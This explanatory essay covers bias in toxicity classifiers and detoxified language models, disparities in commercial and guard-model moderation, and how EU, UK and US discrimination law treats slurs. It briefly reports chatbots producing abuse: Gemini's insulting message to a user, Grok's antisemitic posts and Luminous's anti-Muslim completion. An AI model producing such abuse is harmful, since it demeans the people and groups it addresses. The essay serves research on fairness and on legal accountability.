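Whether a biased classifier harms the group whose name it scores as too toxic depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a website that deletes every comment above a certain score, which makes it hard to discuss topics related to gay people. If the website instead uses the scores to decide which comments its moderators read first, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. If it publishes comments in batches, perhaps nobody is at a disadvantage.

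### African-American English

Classifiers can also learn to treat a dialect as a sign of abuse, even when the text mentions no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that the classifier Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. In African-American English the two sentences mean the same thing, and speakers of the dialect don't consider the longer one rude.

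Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets that paid online workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, then calculated the false positive rate for each dialect:

false positive rate = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts

The first classifier wrongly labeled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as "offensive", compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. The second classifier had lower error rates for its "abusive" label, at 26.0% and 4.5%, but with both classifiers the rate for African-American English was more than five times the rate for English typical of white Americans.

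The first classifier's accuracy alone would suggest the opposite conclusion, because it was right about 94.3% of the tweets in African-American English and 87.5% of the others. It misjudged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English but still had high overall accuracy for the dialect, because the workers had labelled nearly all of its tweets as offensive. Only 5.7% of the classifier's verdicts on these tweets were wrong, so at most about 12% of them (5.7 / 46.3) can have had an inoffensive label. The classifier also made the opposite mistake less often for this dialect, wrongly passing 1.1% of the offensive tweets as harmless, compared with 7.9% of those in white-aligned English.

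Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five datasets of tweets and applied the classifiers to millions of other tweets. One classifier labelled 17% of tweets by users of African-American English as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets by users of white-aligned English. Another labelled 18% of the first group's tweets as abusive, compared with 8% of the second's.

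These are rates of flagging, not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were abusive. Some of the gap could reflect differences in how often each group swears, so Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with a form of a racial slur that many African Americans use casually, the gaps mostly narrowed, and two classifiers labelled the white-aligned tweets as hate speech slightly more often. But among tweets with a common sexist insult, one classifier still labelled 7.4% of the African-American English tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned tweets. Vocabulary therefore explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

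### The people who label the data

Both teams suspected that many of the training labels were wrong. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Some workers saw only the tweet, while others were also shown its likely dialect or asked to think about the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet gave African-American English tweets an average of 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1, for whether anyone might find them offensive. The average was 0.44 with either kind of extra information. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the correct one. But the experiment shows that the label depends on what annotators know about the author.

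Toxicity ratings also depend on annotators' beliefs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe a 2022 study by Sap and others in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would be too strict with Black writers and too lenient with anti-Black abuse.

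Choosing annotators for their politics may not be enough to prevent this. Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled one of the collections that Davidson and colleagues used, and the resulting classifier still labelled African-American English tweets as sexist almost twice as often as the other tweets (2.3% against 1.2%). Both percentages are small, and again nobody knows how many of the tweets were really sexist.

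### What happens to a detoxified model

A language model can inherit these errors from the classifier that developers use to detoxify it. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets. Higher perplexity means that the model predicts the text less well. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model away from toxic text, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

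Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. GeDi, which like DExperts uses another model to adjust word probabilities, raised the ratio to almost 400 at the strongest setting shown. That setting is extreme, but the gap grew with the strength of every method the team tested this way.

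Xu and colleagues also asked people to compare the detoxified models' continuations of tweets with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but their continuations of African-American English were worse and tended to change the subject. A speaker of the dialect might have to switch to standard English to get a sensible answer. A model can also avoid discussing a group altogether, and Xu and colleagues cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

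Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar effects when they filtered the training text. They used Perspective to remove documents that scored above a chosen threshold, then trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. When the prompt was toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 87% to 41%.

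The filtered model was also worse at predicting harmless text, especially text about women and ethnic minorities. The unfiltered model had predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but filtering created a gender gap. Among the ethnic categories, the unfiltered model had predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, but filtering worsened predictions for these sentences the most.

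As detoxification became stronger, human raters agreed less often with Perspective about the continuations it flagged as very likely to be toxic, until most of the flagged texts were false positives. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the flagged continuations contained the word "gay". Perspective also rated the model's continuations as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects, so the gap apparently came from bias in the classifier rather than in the model.

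Measures of prediction can fail in the opposite way and miss a serious bias. Welbl and colleagues show this for filters that block a model's output after it is written. If a filter accepts every kind of text at least a fraction ε of the time, and a text has *n* tokens (words or parts of words), then the filter can raise the model's prediction loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by at most

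−(ln ε) / *n*

per token. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of texts about female actors, so that ε is 0.01. For a text of 100 tokens, the increase is at most 4.6 / 100 = 0.046. The unfiltered model's loss on such texts was about 3.4, so the change would be barely noticeable, although the filter had removed nearly everything about women.

GPT-2 and the model that Welbl and colleagues trained are now very old, and chatbot developers rely more on human feedback than on these steering methods. In 2026, Haq and Saldías gave two newer models instructions in African-American English, and the models almost never refused. But developers still filter training text with classifiers, so the classifiers' errors still matter. Welbl and colleagues thought that a less biased classifier might avoid much of the damage.

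### Commercial filters

Many websites buy their filters from large technology companies. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, with more than five million queries in 2024. The services made very different mistakes on the same texts. The table shows their results on a sample from ToxiGen, in which hateful statements rarely contain slurs or swear words.

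| Service | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% |

The targets of abuse bore almost all of Perspective's errors on this test. Google's service caught more of the abuse but flagged far more harmless text, particularly about some groups. It classified 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, though only half were hateful.

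Hartmann and colleagues then changed only the group named in a sentence, from a majority to a minority. This usually raised the score, most consistently for LGBTQIA+ terms, although terms for Latinos often lowered it. The old cause was still present in the data, since 85% of the sentences with neutral words for minorities in HateXplain, another dataset they used, were labeled hate speech.

The services' dependence on identity words also explains much of what they missed. All of them had trouble with hate speech that named no group or used an unfamiliar name for one, and positive words such as "lucky" or "brave" could lead them to let a hateful sentence through. They were especially likely to miss abuse of LGBTQIA+ people and disabled people. A gay man could therefore have a harmless post about his own life removed and still see veiled abuse of gay people on the same website.

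### Language models as judges

Some platforms now use general language models to decide whether a post is hateful. A language model can use more context than an older classifier, but irrelevant details can also change its output. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that four models sometimes reversed their classifications. The frequency of reversals varied between ethnic groups.

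In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared four language models, two dedicated moderation services and Perspective. They built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with the same set of phrases. They also built separate sets of neutral and positive sentences. Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

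The systems also scored text about particular groups differently. For the same hateful phrases about "woke people", Mistral's service gave an average score of 0.94 and OpenAI's gave 0.42. This gap may be smaller in practice than it looks, because each company sets its own cut-off. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63, so both averages were high enough to be flagged. But different cut-offs don't explain the scores for positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, which were above 0.99 from Mistral's service and 0.03 from OpenAI's.

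The systems differed on sentences that called a group "great people" but referred to it with a slur. When the slur was for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude's scores fit the view that a slur demeans its target whatever the rest of the sentence says. OpenAI's scores seemed to depend on the sentiment of the whole sentence. Companies' filters therefore differ on a question that also divides researchers, and users are unlikely to know which approach their platform uses.

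On average, the seven systems gave higher scores to hateful sentences about sexual orientation (0.82) and race (0.79) than to the same phrases about education level (0.56). Fasching and Lelkes treat this as uneven protection. People who define hate speech by protected groups could reply that the systems were applying that definition correctly. All the sentences came from templates. Two of the language models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now well out of date.

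### Dialects and languages in 2026

Newer filters still make uneven errors. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators, which check a user's written request before or after the generator produces a picture. Rewriting requests in several dialects of English changed the filters' error rates substantially, while random typos that altered the text by a similar amount hardly changed them, so the filters were reacting to more than unfamiliar spelling. Rewriting requests in Indian English made almost no difference, so the problem doesn't affect every non-standard dialect.

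Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells safety software, tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. They used hateful sentences with no slurs or swear words, and harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. Three of the systems were guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe requests. The table shows the results for two versions of Qwen3Guard, released in 2025.

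| Language | Harmless flagged, small version | Harmless flagged, large version | Hateful missed, small version | Hateful missed, large version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.3% | 26.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | 43.4% | 28.7% | 49.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 22.7% | 19.9% | 72.1% | 77.1% |

The large version missed more than three quarters of the hateful sentences in Hindi. It also flagged less harmless text in Hindi than in any other language, because it recognised little of what it was meant to detect. Looking only at false positives would therefore suggest that it treated Hindi speakers best.

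The guard models are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, so they were working outside their intended task. Differences between languages can also arise by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 sentences per language would still show an average gap of about 9 percentage points between the best and worst languages. The gaps in missed hate speech between English and the other two languages are far too large to be due to chance. But the correct answers were less certain in some languages than in others. Individual French annotators had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful.

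### One heading or two

People who disagree about whether slurs count as bias can agree that these unequal errors do. A higher false positive rate for one group is a difference in treatment, which meets the statistical definition of bias. A filter that removes harmless mentions of gay people also treats their identity as indecent, which affects the group's standing. But the wrongly removed text isn't toxic, and the bias is in how the system handles toxicity. This makes it hard to decide whether toxicity and bias belong under one heading.

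One argument for a joint heading is that the two kinds of error affect each other. Sabadin and colleagues trace both to judging a text by its vocabulary, and they warn against correcting one without measuring the other. If a developer makes a filter less sensitive to a dialect, speakers of that dialect lose fewer harmless posts but get less protection from abuse written in it. Kiritchenko and others, whom Sabadin and colleagues cite, had earlier put the silencing of minorities under fairness and missed abuse under safety. With that division, a fairness team could report an improvement without noticing that it had let more abuse through. Sabadin and colleagues take no position on headings, but their argument for measuring the errors together supports using a single one.

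The opposing argument is that a manager who sees "discrimination and toxicity" under one heading may assume that a stricter filter reduces both. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter greatly reduced a model's toxic output but also created a gender gap. If toxicity were a kind of bias, the developer would have to report that bias had both fallen and risen. Separate headings would make this conflict easier to see.

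Each argument depends on what evaluators report under the headings. A single combined score hides the trade-off between flagging harmless text and missing hate speech, and so do two separate scores that different teams never compare. Changing a classifier's threshold always reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but a better classifier can reduce both. In English, the large version of Qwen3Guard flagged harmless text less often than the small one and missed less hate speech. In Arabic, the large version's false positive rate was about 15 percentage points lower, but it missed 14 points more of the hateful sentences.

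## How discrimination law treats slurs and insults

A worker who suffers racist insults may keep the same job at the same pay, so legislators and judges have had to decide whether abuse alone is discrimination. EU law classifies racial harassment as discrimination, while UK law prohibits harassment separately from discrimination. US employment law covers abuse only if the victim can show it was discrimination.

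### Harassment in EU and UK law

The main EU law on race is *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which applies to employment, education, social protection, and goods and services available to the public. Its definition of direct discrimination requires a comparison. Someone must treat one person less favourably, because of racial or ethnic origin, than they treat or would treat another person in a comparable situation.

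Harassment requires no comparison. Under the directive it "shall be deemed to be discrimination" if it meets three conditions:

- the conduct is unwanted and related to racial or ethnic origin;
- its purpose or effect is to violate a person's dignity;
- its purpose or effect is also to create "an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment".

Lawyers use "deemed" when a law treats one thing as another, whether or not it would otherwise qualify. The directive is therefore weak evidence that harassment is discrimination in the ordinary sense. The Council may also have called harassment discrimination for a practical reason. It passed the directive under a treaty article that allowed it to combat discrimination, so the classification brought harassment within its power.

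The UK's *Equality Act 2010* defines harassment in nearly the same words but doesn't classify it as discrimination. Section 25 lists what counts as race discrimination, sex discrimination and so on, and none of the lists includes harassment, which section 26 prohibits separately. The section headed *General interpretation* also excludes harassment from the usual meaning of "detriment", one of the harms for which an employee can claim discrimination. An employee therefore can't normally claim for the same insult as both harassment and discrimination.

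When the law treats harassment and discrimination separately, some conduct can fall under neither. The Act's ban on harassment does not cover sexual orientation in schools, so a pupil whom staff bullied for being gay might have had no claim. The *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010) describe how the Act closes this gap by letting such bullying count as a detriment. AI developers risk a similar gap when one team handles bias and another handles toxicity.

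Whether the law classifies harassment as discrimination matters less in practice than a small difference in how harassment is defined. The EU directive requires conduct that violates dignity *and* creates a hostile environment, while the UK Act requires only one of the two. A single slur might violate someone's dignity without creating a hostile environment. Harassment may therefore be easier to prove under the UK Act, which does not call it discrimination, than under the directive's minimum standard, which does. UK courts must also consider how the victim perceived the conduct and whether it was reasonable for it to have that effect, and they may have to weigh the harasser's freedom of expression.

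The victim does not have to belong to the group being insulted. In an example from the official commentary on section 26 of the *Equality Act 2010*, a white worker sees someone racially abuse a black colleague. The white worker could have her own case if the language also creates an offensive environment for her.

Neither law covers an insult unrelated to a protected characteristic such as race. The UK's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 applies whether or not the abuse concerns a protected ground, according to WageIndicator's *Sexual Harassment*. But it requires a course of conduct, so a single message like the one Gemini sent to Vidhay Reddy would not be enough.

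### Abuse at work in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The statute did not mention harassment, so employees who sued over abuse had to argue that the abuse was discrimination. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), even for victims who had lost no pay. But the abuse must be "sufficiently severe or pervasive" to alter the conditions of the victim's employment. The Court agreed with an earlier ruling that an ethnic slur that merely offends an employee does not alter those conditions.

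In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), a man on an all-male oil crew alleged that colleagues had sexually harassed him. The Supreme Court held that Title VII can cover harassment between people of the same sex, but that the victim must always prove discrimination "because of" sex. The main question is whether members of one sex face worse conditions than members of the other. A victim can show this by comparing how the harasser treated men and women, or by pointing to language so derogatory about one sex that it reveals a general hostility to the presence of that sex at work.

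Some lawyers thought the Supreme Court went too far in *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services, Inc.* The employment lawyers Ware and Johnson (1999) called the decision a "near-complete break with the language and original intent of Title VII" and were unconvinced by Justice Antonin Scalia's assurance that the Court was not turning the statute into a "general civility code".

### The harasser who abuses everyone

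If discrimination means unequal treatment, a supervisor who harasses men and women equally may not be discriminating. An article published by the Federal Bar Association (2008) traces this problem to a footnote in *Barnes v. Costle*, a 1977 appeals court decision. According to the footnote, demanding sexual favours from both men and women would not be sex discrimination.

In *Holman v. Indiana* (2000), a married couple, Steven and Karen Holman, alleged that their supervisor at the state's transport department had separately asked each of them for sex and had retaliated when they refused. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted these allegations for the sake of argument but still dismissed their harassment claims. It reasoned that the supervisor was treating both sexes the same, "albeit badly". The court thought that allowing the claims would turn a law against discrimination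 into a code of workplace civility.

The Holmans and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, objected that this gave a man who had harassed a woman an incentive to harass a man as well, to escape liability. The judges found this unrealistic because harassing a second person would increase his risk of being fired and of being sued under state law. They added that anyone who harassed a man only as cover would not really be treating the sexes equally.

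This is a good answer about incentives, but it doesn't address the more basic objection that two people have each been wronged and neither has a claim under Title VII. The court accepted that result and pointed to state laws against assault and the intentional infliction of emotional distress. People who separate toxicity from bias likewise rely on a second test to detect a model that insults every group equally.

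Other US judges have been less willing to excuse abuse because it was aimed at both sexes. In *Steiner v. Showboat Operating Co.* (1994), a casino supervisor abused both men and women but insulted women in sexual terms. The Ninth Circuit distinguished calling a woman "worthless" from calling her a "worthless broad", and said that using sexual epithets against men too would not have cured his conduct. One of the judges in *Holman* also wrote separately that some equal-opportunity harassers might still be discriminating if their remarks were derogatory enough about one sex. That judge noted that *Oncale* had allowed for discrimination in a workplace with no women for comparison.

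These opinions suggest that *Holman* is a poor guide to slurs. A supervisor who propositions both a husband and a wife may not have expressed contempt for either sex. If he used a different ethnic slur for each member of his staff, each slur would be evidence of hostility to that person's group. A court that followed *Steiner* could find discrimination in each case, but a court that required unequal treatment might find none.

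| | EU directive on race | UK Equality Act | US Title VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is harassment discrimination? | Yes, by definition | No, it is a separate wrong | Only if it is "because of" a protected trait |
| Is a comparison needed? | No | No | Often, though hostile language can be enough |
| How bad must it be? | It violates dignity and creates a hostile environment | Either is enough | Severe or pervasive |
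| Slurs against every group equally | Covered, if related to race or ethnicity | Covered, if related to a listed characteristic | Courts disagree |
| Insult unrelated to any protected trait | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

EU and UK law differ on whether harassment is discrimination, but a harasser who abuses everyone has the same legal position under both, because neither requires a comparison with how other people are treated. None of the three laws covers purely personal insults, and in this respect they resemble the middle view, which classifies abuse by its target.

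### Slurs written by a chatbot

These laws assume a human harasser. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) examines how far EU law also covers text and images that an AI system generates. It is a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI*, published in December 2025. The preprint server arXiv had removed its copy because Hacker, who submitted it, lacked the right to agree to the licence, so the removal does not reflect on the argument.

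In the June 2024 version, Hacker and colleagues divide discriminatory output into two types. The first, demeaning and abusive content, includes insults, hate speech and stereotypes, and a single output can be enough to show it. A German model called Luminous, for example, completed "Muslims are…" with words that meant "the enemies of humanity". The second, inadequate representation, shows only across many outputs, as when a model keeps linking men with well-paid jobs. This division resembles the one between instance and distributional harms, except that both types count as discriminatory.

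The legal categories are different. Hacker and colleagues sort model outputs into content that leads to a discriminatory decision, content that amounts to harassment, and hard cases that fit neither.

A statement can itself be direct discrimination under two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Feryn* (2008), a company director said publicly that the firm was recruiting but would not hire immigrants. In the later *Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI*, a man said on the radio that he would not employ gay people in his firm, which was not recruiting at the time. The Court treated such statements as discrimination because they deter people from applying. Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions from the rulings: the statement must be public, it must have a real link to an employer's recruitment policy, and people must at least be able to see it as decisively influencing hiring.

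Suppose a shop's chatbot writes that gay people should not be hired. Hacker and colleagues argue that even a private chat can count as public, because users may reasonably assume the model gives other people the same answer. The other two conditions are harder to meet, because the chatbot doesn't decide whom the shop employs and its answer probably doesn't reflect company policy. The statement would probably not be direct discrimination unless it came from a recruitment tool.

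Harassment fits slurs better because it concerns the words themselves and does not require intent. However, one slur in an otherwise helpful conversation may not create a hostile environment, which the EU definition requires. The EU directive on race covers services available to the public, which could include a chatbot, but some other directives, including the one on sexual orientation, cover only employment. An anti-gay slur from the same chatbot might therefore fall outside EU discrimination law, though national law may go further. Title VII also covers only employment.

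Hacker and colleagues propose that the company that provides the model and the company that deploys it should be jointly liable for what the chatbot writes, so that a victim could claim the full amount from either. Victims then wouldn't have to work out whether the training data, the developer's safety training or the deployer's instructions caused the slur.

Criminal law on hate speech is separate from discrimination law. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise publicly inciting violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Grok's antisemitic posts on X met at least the requirement of being public, which a slur in a private chat usually doesn't meet.

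### Bias that appears only in aggregate

Polite stereotypes and unequal representation are mostly hard cases for discrimination law. If a model generates advice that women would suit the reception desk, and a manager rejects a woman for a different post because of it, the rejection is ordinary sex discrimination, however polite the advice was. If the manager ignores the advice, nobody has lost a job, and one polite sentence probably does not create a hostile environment. The law can therefore apply more easily to a stereotype than to a slur when the stereotype affects a decision, and less easily when it does not.

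Unequal representation is even harder for discrimination law to address. In principle, a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination. But when a model writes thousands of stories in which the doctor is a man, it may be impossible to identify a woman who was worse off because of them. Hacker and colleagues suggest new legal concepts for such harms, along with compulsory testing and audits.

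A more general problem, according to *Epistemic Subordination* (2026), is that discrimination law compares a challenged practice with a neutral baseline, while generative AI reproduces the majority culture's outlook as its statistical default. A comparison with that default would make the majority's view look neutral. This problem is much less serious for slurs, which the EU and UK can prohibit as harassment without a baseline. The paper also cites Towfigh's argument that lawmakers designed discrimination law for misconduct by identifiable people. That problem affects slurs too, because a victim still has to find somebody to hold responsible.

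### Discrimination tests and AI statutes

Regulators increasingly rely on tests to find discrimination in AI systems, but the tests may not measure what the law prohibits. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) note that the main US doctrines concern decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. Toxic content about protected groups is harder to fit into these doctrines. In one of their case studies, a standard test of whether a model performs equally well for different groups did not reveal that using the model could lead an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic job candidates than white ones.

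Their other case studies concern the reliability of tests. In red teaming, testers try to provoke bad output, and the results vary with the method, so an unfair model could pass. Tests that use single questions may miss what happens in longer conversations, and users can change a model's behaviour by adjusting its settings. Zollo and colleagues warn that companies may, even unintentionally, settle on a test that makes their system look fair. Tests for slurs can have the same problem, because testers usually have to provoke the abuse.

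The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is mainly a product safety law, though *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU* (2025) notes that it has some specific provisions on discriminatory uses of AI. The Act relies on existing law for the meaning of discrimination. Under that law, a racial slur counts only if it meets the directive's definition of harassment or amounts to direct or indirect discrimination, and a personal insult like Gemini's does not count.

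The AI Act could still lead developers to test for abuse. It requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing such as red teaming, and to reduce systemic risks. The Act identifies these models partly by whether training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It does not specify how much abuse is acceptable or require developers to compare abuse between groups. Its stricter rules on biased training data apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, which do not normally include general chatbots.

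The EU's Digital Services Act deals more directly with harmful content, but it applies mainly to online platforms and other intermediaries, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers companies that provide generative AI. Other EU and national laws define what content is illegal, so whether a platform must remove a chatbot's slur as illegal content can differ between member states.
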